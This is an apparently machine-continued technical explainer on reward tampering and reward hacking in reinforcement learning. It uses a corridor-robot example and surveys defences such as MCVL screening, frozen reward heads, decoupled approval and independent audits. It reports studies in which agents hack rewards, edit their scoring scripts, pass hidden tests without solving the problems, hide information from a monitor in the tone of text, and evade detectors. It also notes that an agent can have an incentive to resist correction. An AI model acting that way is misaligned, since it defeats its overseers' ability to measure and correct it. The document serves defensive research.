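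After the change of plan, the agent can forget its real task instead. The robot spends 97% of its steps in cell 3 and cleans cell 0 by chance only about once in two million steps. Within 100,000 steps, the last cleaning rewards leave the buffer, and a neural network may stop predicting a reward of 1 for cleaning. Keeping a separate store of genuine task experience would prevent this. *Event Tables* describes such stores for chosen kinds of event, but a store for events with unusually high reward would also preserve the accident.

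### Deleting the false reading

Deleting the accident's transition early can prevent the change of plan. With uniform sampling and a buffer of 100,000, a designer who deletes it within 5,000 steps has a 94% chance of doing so before the second pass. With prioritised sampling and no weights, the chance is below 2%.

Deletion doesn't undo earlier training. After one pass, the prediction for cell 3 is 1.0, and a separate entry keeps that value, so the next accident would need only one more pass. The designers should also restore the reward head from a copy saved before the accident. If the value function trains on observed rewards, as in TD-MPC2 and MuZero, they have to restore that too.

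Once the robot has changed its plan, deleting the original transition does almost nothing, because new false readings keep arriving. Deleting all the false readings helps only briefly, because the predicted reward is still high.

Deleting the false readings from the buffer gets the robot out of cell 3 much sooner, but the designers have to repair the channel first. Suppose the buffer is full of readings from cell 3 when they repair the channel. If they leave those readings there, the head keeps averaging old readings of 10 with new readings of 0, and the robot stays until about 91% of the readings are new, which takes about 91,000 steps. If they delete the false readings, the robot leaves after about 130 steps, provided the head still predicts reward for cleaning.

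The designers can remove only the false reward from a transition and continue to train the world model on the state, action and next state, which are correct. Identifying false reward readings, or keeping them out of the buffer, is a separate problem.

### Learning from rewards that are sometimes false

Methods from robust statistics can learn from data that contain some false values without identifying each one. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, apply them to Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action in each state. They prove that ordinary Q-learning can end up arbitrarily far from the correct values even if only a small fraction of rewards is false.

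The proof uses a state where going left gives a reward of $d$ and going right gives $-d$. If $d$ is 1, an attacker who replaces 1% of the readings for "left" with −199 lowers their average from 1 to −1. Replacing 1% of the readings for "right" with 199 raises their average from −1 to 1, and the agent learns to prefer the wrong action.

Their remedy keeps every past reward for each combination of state and action and estimates the average from this history:

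1. Split the readings into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a low and a high cut-off.
3. Average the second half after moving any reading beyond a cut-off to that cut-off. (This is a version of the trimmed mean.)
4. If the resulting estimate is still implausibly large, reduce it to a limit based on the known range of rewards.

The remaining error grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, however extreme the false readings are. The 2024 guarantee requires this fraction to be below 1/16 and assumes that the agent samples every state and action at each iteration. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the guarantee to an agent that visits one state at a time, with any corrupted fraction below one half. It also shows that if genuine rewards contain no noise, a median eventually recovers them exactly.

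Both papers assume that most readings for each state and action are true. In their later model, each reading has the same chance of being corrupted wherever the agent is. A tampered state breaks this assumption. While the robot is still cleaning, only about one reading in 58,000 is false overall, but every reading from cell 3 is false. The median and trimmed mean of the cell 3 readings are both 10.

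The last step of the method can still help because it uses information from outside the readings. If the designers know that no genuine reward exceeds 1, an estimate of 10 is clearly too high. During its first iterations, the 2024 version would reduce the estimate to 2, but the robot would still leave because 2 is above the threshold of 1.17. The 2026 version replaces an estimate beyond its limit with 0, which happens to be the intended reward in cell 3. But the variant for unknown reward ranges uses a limit that grows over time, so it would eventually accept the 10.

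Some tasks resist corrupted rewards without any special algorithm. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can impose a chosen policy while making total changes to the rewards that become negligible relative to the length of training. In tasks where this is impossible, the attacker has to keep changing the rewards at a steady rate. That requirement doesn't protect the agent in the corridor, because nothing limits how much false reward the fault can add.

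### What to choose and what to log

Uniform sampling is the safer starting point for the reward head. A designer who needs prioritised replay for the value function can still train the reward head on separate uniform batches. If both must share batches, a low $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of 1 from the start limit the extra influence of an accident, but they also slow learning from genuine rare rewards. Priorities based on reward or total return are the riskiest choice because false readings continue to be sampled more often even after the head has learned them.

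Buffer size mainly determines how long it takes before a false reading is used in training a second time. The buffer should be large enough that someone can find and delete the reading within that time, and the designers should save copies of the reward head and value function at shorter intervals. Trimmed means and medians are worth using against random corruption, but not against a state whose reward reading is always too high.

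The share of each batch that comes from high-error transitions is the warning sign to log. In the corridor, "high" could mean a reward error above 1, the largest genuine reward. With a buffer of 100,000, a single accident appears in about one batch in 3,000 under uniform sampling and about one in 200 under prioritised sampling. Other tasks need their own baseline, because Schaul and colleagues found that a few large errors among many small ones were normal in Atari and that the pattern differed substantially between games.

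The log should also record which transitions these are and how often training has drawn each one. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a replay method for language models, tracks the age and lifetime replay count of its data. The paper found that older data were less often compatible with the current policy, but some of the newest data were also unsuitable, so age alone would be a poor basis for an alarm.

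The signal is brief because, after the robot changes its plan, it collects false readings so quickly that the head learns to predict them within about 700 steps. In those steps, only about 20 of the 5,600 samples in the training batches have a high error, and the share then falls back towards zero while the robot remains in cell 3. An average over 100,000 steps would hide this brief rise, so the alarm has to use short windows and stay on until someone has checked the transitions that triggered it.

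## Screening experiences before the agent learns from them

Statistical filters cannot detect the false reading in cell 3, because every reading from that cell is false in the same way. Another way to screen a reading is to predict how the agent would behave after learning from it and score that behaviour with the agent's current reward predictions. If the corridor robot learned from a reading of 10, it would stop cleaning and stand in cell 3. Its current predictions give that behaviour almost no value, which is a reason to discard the reading before it enters the replay buffer.

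### Judging a change of goals by the current goals

The idea comes from theoretical work on agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent has a utility function, which rates how good an outcome is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that the agent will not choose to change this function if it evaluates the change with its current one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three types of agent. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it gains by adopting one that is easy to satisfy. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but overlooks how modifying itself would change its later actions, so it may damage itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but predicts those changes, so it resists harmful modifications.

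The corridor robot is most like the ignorant agent, since its planner does not model retraining. It has no reason to seek a new goal but can acquire one by accident.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to reinforcement learning and call it current-RF (reward function) optimization. At every decision, the agent simulates possible futures and adds up the rewards its current reward function assigns to them, so changing the reward function doesn't by itself raise a plan's score.

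The analysis compares two versions of the agent. One ignores the effect of future changes to its reward function. It has no incentive to tamper or to stop its designers from correcting it, but it will walk across a tile that flips its reward settings if the shortest path leads that way. The other takes such changes into account, so it avoids the tile but also has an incentive to prevent corrections.

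Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a grid-world experiment in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent can push around the words that define what earns reward. The designers want diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper with the reward, while the current-RF (current reward function) agent did not. It collected less observed reward but did the intended task much better.

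That agent was model-free. It had one value function for rocks and one for diamonds, and the current reward setting determined which it maximized. If it pushed the reward word by accident, it could still switch to rocks.

### Why a learned reward head does not qualify

Current-RF optimization requires query access, the ability to look up the reward of an imagined state without visiting it. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be feasible in many applications because the reward function is usually a computer program. The program also has to accept the agent's internal description of a state as input. If the corridor robot could query a rule such as "1 for cleaning in cell 0, otherwise 0", it would assign a reward of 0 to standing in cell 3, whatever the channel delivered.

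Planning with a reward head looks much like planning with the current reward function, since both supply rewards for imagined states. But there is no reason for the current reward function to assign a high reward to tampering, whereas a head trained on tampered rewards will predict them if it is accurate. Everitt and colleagues, for example, describe an agent that walks onto the reward tiles a couple of times by accident, learns what they do and then prefers to tamper.

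Some designers cannot offer query access because their reward comes from a person's reactions or from a physical measurement that no program reproduces. They can still control which reward readings the reward predictor learns from.

### How Modification-Considering Value Learning works

Modification-Considering Value Learning, or MCVL, is the method that Opryshko and colleagues developed to put this principle into practice. It wraps around an existing learner that uses a replay buffer. Before screening starts, the agent trains a reward head and a value function on seed data that contain no reward hacking. Each new transition then goes through up to four steps:

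1. **Surprise trigger.** The method compares the observed reward with the reward head's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, the transition goes straight into the buffer. The threshold was 0.05 in the grid worlds, where rewards ranged from −1 to 1.
2. **Two forecasts.** If the reward is surprising, the method copies the agent's networks twice and gives both copies the same number of training updates, usually 5,000 in the grid worlds. One copy trains on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. The live agent does not change.
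3. **Frozen scorer.** The method runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the live agent's reward head and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. **Accept rule.** If the policy that trained with the transition scores at least as high as the other one, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise the method discards it and resets the environment.

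The score of a run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n),$$

where $R$ is the reward head and $Q$ is the value function for state $s$ and action $a$. In most grid worlds $n$ was 30, and the method averaged the score over 20 runs.

Because the scorer stays fixed, a false reading cannot raise the score of the behaviour it encourages. Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about whether an agent that foresees its own retraining would judge the result by its old predictions or its new ones. MCVL is designed to use the old predictions.

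The second forecast includes the new transition in every training batch. With ordinary sampling, a buffer of 100,000 transitions and batches of 32, about half of all 5,000-update forecasts would include the transition at most once, and could then miss its long-term effect on the agent.

### The robot's first reading of 10

Suppose the designers first train the robot in a copy of the corridor without the fault. The head learns to predict 1 for cleaning cell 0 and 0 for everything else, and the value function learns the matching values. The robot then starts work in the faulty corridor, strays into cell 3 and reads a reward of 10.

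The move from cell 2 into cell 3 has already entered the buffer unchecked, because its reward was 0, as predicted. The forecast needs that move because it can learn a route to cell 3 only from stored moves. The reading of 10 differs from the predicted reward by 10, so it triggers the check.

The policy trained without the reading keeps the robot cleaning. Its predicted rewards over 30 steps come to 15.7, and the value function adds 4.3 for later steps, for a total of 20. The policy trained with the reading moves the robot to cell 3 and keeps it there. The frozen head predicts 0 for all 30 steps. The value function adds 3.5 because its estimate includes rewards for the robot eventually walking back and cleaning. Since 3.5 is less than 20, the method discards the reading and returns the robot to cell 0. The head still predicts 0 for cell 3, and the method will check the next accidental reading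 in the same way.

But the forecasts and scores would be the same if the reading were true. If cell 3 contained a new job that was really worth 10 per step, the method would discard a valuable discovery. The check detects that a reading would draw the agent away from behaviour it already values. Whether that is bad depends on how well the seed data represent the intended reward.

The same check can also preserve a mistaken goal. Suppose the channel works but the head wrongly predicts 10 for cell 3. The robot walks there and reads 0. If learning from this reading would send the robot back to cleaning, the frozen head scores the change as a loss, and the method discards the reading. Opryshko and colleagues warn that miscalibrated initial predictions can entrench bad preferences. Screening therefore has to begin before the first accident, with a head the designers have good reason to trust.

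A deliberate change to the task can cause the same problem. If the designers start rewarding the robot for cleaning cell 2 instead of cell 0, they may have to switch the screen off or supply new seed data.

### What the guarantee covers

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the accept rule. Suppose the score of each forecast policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected return under the intended reward. (This $\varepsilon$ is not the exploration rate.) The difference between two scores can then be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, which has three consequences:

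- If learning from a transition would lower the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, the method rejects the transition.
- If learning from it would raise the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, the method accepts it.
- If the method accepts a transition, the forecast loss of intended return is at most $2\varepsilon$.

When the scoring runs use the true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance, the error has the bound

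$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q.$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the reward head's largest error relative to the intended reward, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the value function's largest error for the policy under test.

In the corridor, $\varepsilon_R$ is 0 after clean training, but $\varepsilon_Q$ is 19 because the value function assigns 20 to cleaning cell 0, while a policy that cleans once and then leaves for cell 3 earns an intended reward of only 1. With 30 scoring steps, $2\varepsilon$ is therefore at most 8.2. Learning from the false reading would reduce the intended reward by 20, which exceeds this bound, so the guarantee covers this accident. With 10 scoring steps, the bound rises to 22.8 and the guarantee no longer applies, although comparing the scores would still lead to rejection. The guarantee requires at least 13 scoring steps in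 the corridor.

If the reward of 10 in cell 3 were genuine, $\varepsilon_R$ would be 10 and the margin would exceed 300. Rejecting the reading would not violate the theorem, but the theorem would not usefully protect against rejecting it.

The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. Each accepted transition may lose up to $2\varepsilon$, and the proof does not rule out these losses adding up. The surprise trigger, meanwhile, lets small errors through without a check. If a fault inflated the reward gradually, each reading could stay within 0.05 of the prediction while the head learned to predict higher and higher rewards.

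### Seven tasks with a built-in exploit

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and in three robot tasks that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of the misleading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upward by stepping on arrow tiles | A faulty tile at the bottom gives +5, and using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment tile | The tile carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent, which happens half the time |
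| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a small region gives +50 |
| Ant | Run forward on four legs | Hard impacts at speed trigger a sensor fault that adds a bonus |
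| HalfCheetah | Run forward on two legs | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground triggers a sensor fault that adds a bonus |

Opryshko and colleagues applied MCVL to DDQN in the grid worlds and to TD3 in the robot tasks. They compared it with the same learner without screening, with an "Oracle" that trained on the intended reward, and with a policy frozen after pretraining. They ran every agent with ten random seeds.

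Random exploration quickly finds the exploits in the grid worlds, so the clean data there came from safe versions without the exploits. In the robot tasks, where random exploration does not find them quickly, random actions in the full environment were enough to produce clean data.

The ordinary learners hacked the reward in all seven tasks, while MCVL's final performance on the intended task was comparable to the Oracle's. In HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. In three of the grid worlds, MCVL reached strong performance sooner than the Oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that, early in training, rejecting transitions that would have sharply changed behaviour worked as a kind of curriculum.

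The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL in the robot tasks, so the screened agents must have kept learning useful things after pretraining. In a control version of Box Moving, the agent could collect the +5 at the top of the grid without interfering with the box. MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy, so it does not reject a reward merely for being unexpected.

But in Tomato Watering, the method worked only with a scoring model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The head and value function can do little if the simulated observations already contain the illusion.

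### The hidden button in Reacher

Reacher most closely resembles the accident in the corridor. A jointed arm has 50 steps to bring its tip to a target, which is placed at random in each episode. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort, so a genuine reward is never above 0. The hidden button gives a single reward of 50 after 15 steps in a row, and Opryshko and colleagues kept it in the same small region in every episode.

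The agent first takes 30,000 random steps (600 full episodes), during which it is very unlikely to press the button. Training then teaches the arm to go to the target and stay there. Eventually, the target falls inside the button region in one of the episodes. The arm goes to the target and stays there, as its designers want, and after 15 steps it receives the reward of 50.

TD3 consistently discovered the exploit this way and then pursued the bonus at the expense of the task. MCVL filtered out the transitions that would have taught it to do the same. The arm's skill at its task caused the accident, so a safety test with random actions would have been falsely reassuring.

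In that episode, pressing the button and reaching the target are the same behaviour. A check limited to that episode might have found no difference between the two forecast policies, and the accept rule would then have admitted the transition. MCVL instead scored each policy on 100 runs from different starting states, with targets in different places. A policy that always goes to the button misses most of those targets, and the frozen head predicts the distance penalties but not the bonus.

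Reacher is also an easy case for a simple limit on the range of rewards, because a designer who knew the reward formula could reject any reading above 0 without needing a forecast.

### What failed

Opryshko and colleagues compared their method with simpler versions in Box Moving. One version compared the policy before and after each gradient step instead of forecasting thousands of updates. It did not reliably prevent hacking, because a single step rarely changes behaviour until earlier steps have already raised the agent's estimates.

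In the corridor, for example, suppose small updates gradually raise the head's prediction for cell 3. The robot keeps cleaning until the prediction passes 1.17, so there is nothing for the check to flag before then. But by then the scorer already gives the walk to cell 3 a value of almost 20. Cleaning has a value of 20, and ordinary noise could hide such a small difference.

A second version discarded every transition with a surprising reward. It lost useful data and never reached the best performance. The full method forecast the effect of only the surprising transitions. It performed as well as checking every transition and took less computation.

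Another version kept the rejected transitions but replaced their rewards with a large penalty. This was less effective than discarding them, because the penalties built up in the buffer and affected later forecasts. Once the forecast policy has learned to avoid the exploit, its forecasts no longer show the effect of a new false reading, so the check becomes less reliable.

Penalties can work when detection does not depend on forecasts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a language model that could obtain reward by editing the files that tested its answers. Comparing the files before and after revealed the tampering, and a fixed penalty for it let performance on the real task recover and keep improving. Filtering the data once, before reinforcement learning, kept hacking near zero throughout the run.

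Without clean pretraining, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. Some seeds avoided hacking after 100 steps of pretraining in the safe version of Box Moving, and all ten did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy. The head apparently needs only a rough estimate of what the task rewards.

Opryshko and colleagues also describe several failures in early trials, each with a practical remedy:

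- With too few scoring steps, a policy that stood still at an exploit could outscore an honest one that had to cross unrewarding states first. Longer runs solved this.
- When they compared a single forecast with the current policy, the forecast sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer. They added the second forecast to make the comparison fair.
- After a rejection, the method sometimes missed another false reading in the same episode, because the buffer no longer held a connected route to it. Resetting the environment fixed this.
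- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent could not remove a rock once it was in the goal area, so every policy scored the same from that point on. They therefore scored policies from the start of an episode.

Detection also became less consistent when the environment looked different from the seed data. In Absent Supervisor, drawing ten supervisors instead of one caused this by making the head's predictions inaccurate, even though the rules stayed the same.

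A screen that catches only some exploits can steer an agent towards the rest. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), language models still hacked after training that filtered out or penalized the hacks a monitor detected, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. The paper's method instead concentrates hacking in one part of the network, and removing that part after training reduced all types of hacking to nearly zero.

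### Freezing the reward head

A simpler safeguard is to freeze the reward head after training it on the clean data. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with an agent that screened out no transitions and kept updating its policy and value function. It calculated the training targets for both from the frozen head's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This is about as close as a learned head can come to current-RF optimization.

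The frozen head matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. In those tasks, most of the protection seems to come from clean reward predictions, and screening adds little to average performance.

In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, the agent's performance collapsed. Nine of its ten seeds did worse than the worst Oracle seed, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. The observed reward was also low, so the agent was pursuing errors in its own frozen head. A head that keeps learning from screened data could correct such errors. The frozen head also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because MCVL had a scoring model without the illusion.

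Individual runs could perform badly even where the average was good. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen head until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, and its real performance collapsed. In HalfCheetah, three frozen-head runs and one MCVL run ended below the worst Oracle run. In Ant, three frozen-head runs and two MCVL runs did.

The corridor robot would be safe with a frozen head that predicts 0 for cell 3, as long as its value function also learned from the head. The value functions in TD-MPC2, MuZero and the 2025 version of DreamerV3 also train on stored rewards, so the designers would have to both freeze the head and replace those rewards with the head's predictions.

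A frozen head cannot learn about genuine new rewards, but MCVL may also reject many of them. Freezing is therefore the sensible first choice when the clean data cover the task thoroughly. Screening becomes more attractive when the head's mistakes still need correcting.

### What screening costs and where it remains untested

A check in a typical grid world takes 10,000 extra learning updates and 1,200 simulated steps. The whole of the agent's main training run there also takes 10,000 updates, so frequent checks are expensive. In the robot tasks, where checks were rarer relative to the length of training, Opryshko and colleagues report these training times:

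| Task | TD3 alone | With MCVL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

For the corridor robot, the amount of computation that screening needs depends on the exploration schedule. While the robot is cleaning, an accident triggers a check only about once every 58,000 steps. If it begins with 1,000 random steps, however, it reaches cell 3 about 40 times, because each rejection sends it back to cell 0. Those checks would need 400,000 updates. A pretrained robot already knows its task, so the designers can leave out the initial random steps.

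The need for clean seed data is harder to avoid. Random exploration would be a poor source in the corridor, since the robot would soon collect readings of 10. The designers would instead need a safe copy of the environment, human demonstrations, or recordings that someone had already checked. They would also have to know enough about the fault to be sure the data did not include it.

In six of the seven tasks, the scoring runs used the environment's true dynamics, which designers of real robots don't have. In the seventh, Box Moving, they used a small network trained to predict the dynamics from 50 episodes of random exploration, and it worked as well as the real environment. Both policies are tested in the same model, so its errors matter only if they change which policy scores higher. The Box Moving result is encouraging, but the environment is very simple.

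The paper also found that keeping an agent close to a safe policy often blocked real improvements as well as hacking. It tested no agents that plan, and used the reward head only to screen experience for the model-free agents DDQN and TD3.

### Changes for a Dreamer-type agent

In DreamerV2, a stored reward affects behaviour only after the reward head has learned it. Each forecast would therefore have to retrain a copy of the head, then train copies of the policy and value function in imagination. Without retraining the head, a forecast would detect no danger in any reading. The scorer would be a separate copy of the head and value function, saved before the update.

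The world model should stay fixed during the comparison because Dreamer's reward head takes as input the world model's internal description of a state, not the state itself. If the two forecasts changed that description in different ways, the frozen head's predictions could be wrong for both, which would make the scores unreliable.

The buffer would also need to change. Dreamer trains on sequences, and deleting a whole transition would leave a gap, so the screen should remove only the suspect reward. It would also have to finish before the next online update, because DreamerV3 trains on its newest experience first.

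The surprise trigger could fire too often. DreamerV3's reward head failed to predict many genuine rare rewards, and each would start a resource-intensive check. Designers might run fewer checks by testing similar surprises as a group, but a harmless reading and a harmful one in the same group would then get the same result.

Screening may take much less computation for an agent that searches at decision time. For a simple planner that uses only predicted rewards, the designers could train a copy of the reward predictor on the new reading, make one plan with each predictor and score both plans with the original. For TD-MPC2 and MuZero, the designers would also have to update the value function for the forecast, and for MuZero the policy that guides the search.

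Tampering with observations would still be a problem for all of these agents, and for agents that can query the reward function directly. In Tomato Watering, the scoring model had access to the true state. A Dreamer-type agent would need a similar source of information that the fault could not affect.

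## Checking rewards against a source the agent cannot influence

Engineers usually test a predictor on data held out from training. For the corridor robot, they might set aside every tenth transition, train the reward head on the rest and measure its error on the held-out transitions. This test cannot reveal tampering because the held-out rewards come from the same channel as the training rewards. Each held-out transition that begins in cell 3 also has an observed reward of 10.

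| Reward head's prediction for cell 3 | Squared error on held-out readings | Squared error against the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 66 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

The held-out error is lowest when the reward head has fully learned the false reward, so engineers who save several versions of the head and keep the one with the lowest error will pick the one that is most wrong about the task.

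An independent check measures the intended reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot alter. In the corridor, a ceiling camera with its own power supply could record the robot, and a person could judge from the recording whether the robot cleaned cell 0. This check gives cell 3 a reward of 0, whatever the reward channel delivers.

Data the agent has never seen can still share the flaws of the data it has seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems with visible tests and hid up to ten further tests per problem. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a program that did not solve the problem in general but passed both sets of tests, because the hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gap. Some programs written without cheating failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Language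 models that read the submitted code were much better at detecting cheating than the hidden tests, which added little.

Testing the agent on a new task can fail for a similar reason. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for bonus rewards that would help agents learn two grid-world tasks. The selected reward also helped on a third task that was not used in the search. Metoyer then added a free action that reset the agent's artificial needs, which immediately gave the agent the bonus. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%. Testing on the third task had not revealed this problem because that task did not contain the exploit.

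### What an agent can learn from a corrupt channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem mathematically. They add a corruption function $C_s$ to the usual model of an environment. It turns the true reward of state $s$ into the observed one:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

$\dot{R}$ is the true (intended) reward and $\hat{R}$ is the observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two may be equal in most states. Regret measures failure as the true reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knew the environment from the start.

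"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that no agent does well if every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its total true rewards in the two environments over $t$ steps add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other.

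In their example, a house robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot could distrust the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but its readings are equally consistent with the shower reward being true and the cake reward being false. The corridor robot has the same problem because its readings don't rule out that standing in cell 3 is its real task.

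Knowing something about the corruption may still not be enough. Suppose the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some of these environments, an agent that tries to maximize true reward and uses the readings only as evidence still has an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state that looks best.

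The difficulty is that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state inflates its own reward, no other reading contradicts it. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent receive readings about other states. If corruption depends only on where the agent is when it receives a reading, and at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state in either of two situations:

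- It can observe that state's reward from a place that the designers know is safe.
- It can observe it from more than $2q$ states, so that the correct readings outvote the false ones.

With one corrupt cell in the corridor, three observing cells are enough. If the robot can check the reward for standing in cell 3 from any cell, it observes 0 from cells 0, 1 and 2 and 10 from cell 3, so the majority is right. If two cells might be corrupt, the robot would need five observing cells. The corridor has only four, so the designers would have to provide a safe place, such as a charging dock in their laboratory.

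The vote works against faults that depend on the robot's location. It does not help if the supervisor wrongly believes that cell 3 is valuable, because the robot then gets the same wrong answer everywhere. Without any limit on corruption, the impossibility result also applies to decoupled feedback, since readings that are all false in a consistent way look just like readings that are all true. The designers therefore need some reason from outside the data to trust at least part of the feedback. (The paper's other remedy, quantilisation, needs no second source, because the agent picks at random among high-reward options.)

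### REALab and decoupled approval

In 2020, DeepMind researchers tested decoupled feedback on REALab, the simulated 3D platform where movable blocks store the reward. The main type of register encodes the reward value as the distance between two blocks. According to Kumar and colleagues, moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other also falsifies all later readings.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the value written to the register.

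Decoupled approval trains an agent on approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for a rating of the other, $k$. Training uses only the rating of $k$. If $a$ knocks a register out of place and makes the rating false, that rating goes to $k$, which did not cause the error.

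Suppose tampering adds the same amount $c_{s'}$ to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. The expected policy-gradient update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the true rating and $\pi$ is the policy. The last term splits into two factors because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its second factor is always zero, so the false amount has no effect on average. An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so this split is impossible and training reinforces the tampering.

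| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL on rewards from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
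| Standard RL on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The better decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent that trained on true rewards and had nothing to gain from tampering. Most of the improvement over standard RL came from using approval, because an agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no reason to walk to a distant register. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

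The agents in the experiment had a very good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Training took about 100 million steps, and each agent's results are averaged over only two runs. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded is good.

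These agents had no reward head, but designers could apply the same idea to one. They could train the corridor robot's reward head on ratings of randomly chosen cells instead of readings from the cell the robot is in. While the robot is cleaning cell 0, the fault is inactive, so a supervisor's rating of cell 3 reaches the head as 0.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also combines approval with short-sighted training. In one test, a grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but fully short-sighted agents trained with approval did not.

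*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports published results for a neural-network version, in which ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned classifiers. The best of these runs also had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Most of these settings had a single run of at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original, so the agents may have learned too little to cheat.

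Approval stops being independent if it depends on outcomes the agent can shape. In another MONA task, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen model responded to it. In the corridor, a supervisor who rated "go to cell 3" by sending the robot there and reading the reward channel would make a similar mistake.

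Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested something closer to an audit. Language-model agents had to improve machine-learning programs, and the script that calculated their score was in a folder they could edit. The agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the episodes. None of these attempts affected the result when a clean copy of the script, stored outside the folder, calculated the score. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. It did not stop a scripted attack that read the test data during training, which succeeded every time until the researchers also blocked access to that data.

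None of these agents retrained a reward head and planned with it, so the experiments show how checks behave in general but not how well a check would protect a Dreamer-type agent.

### An audit schedule for the corridor

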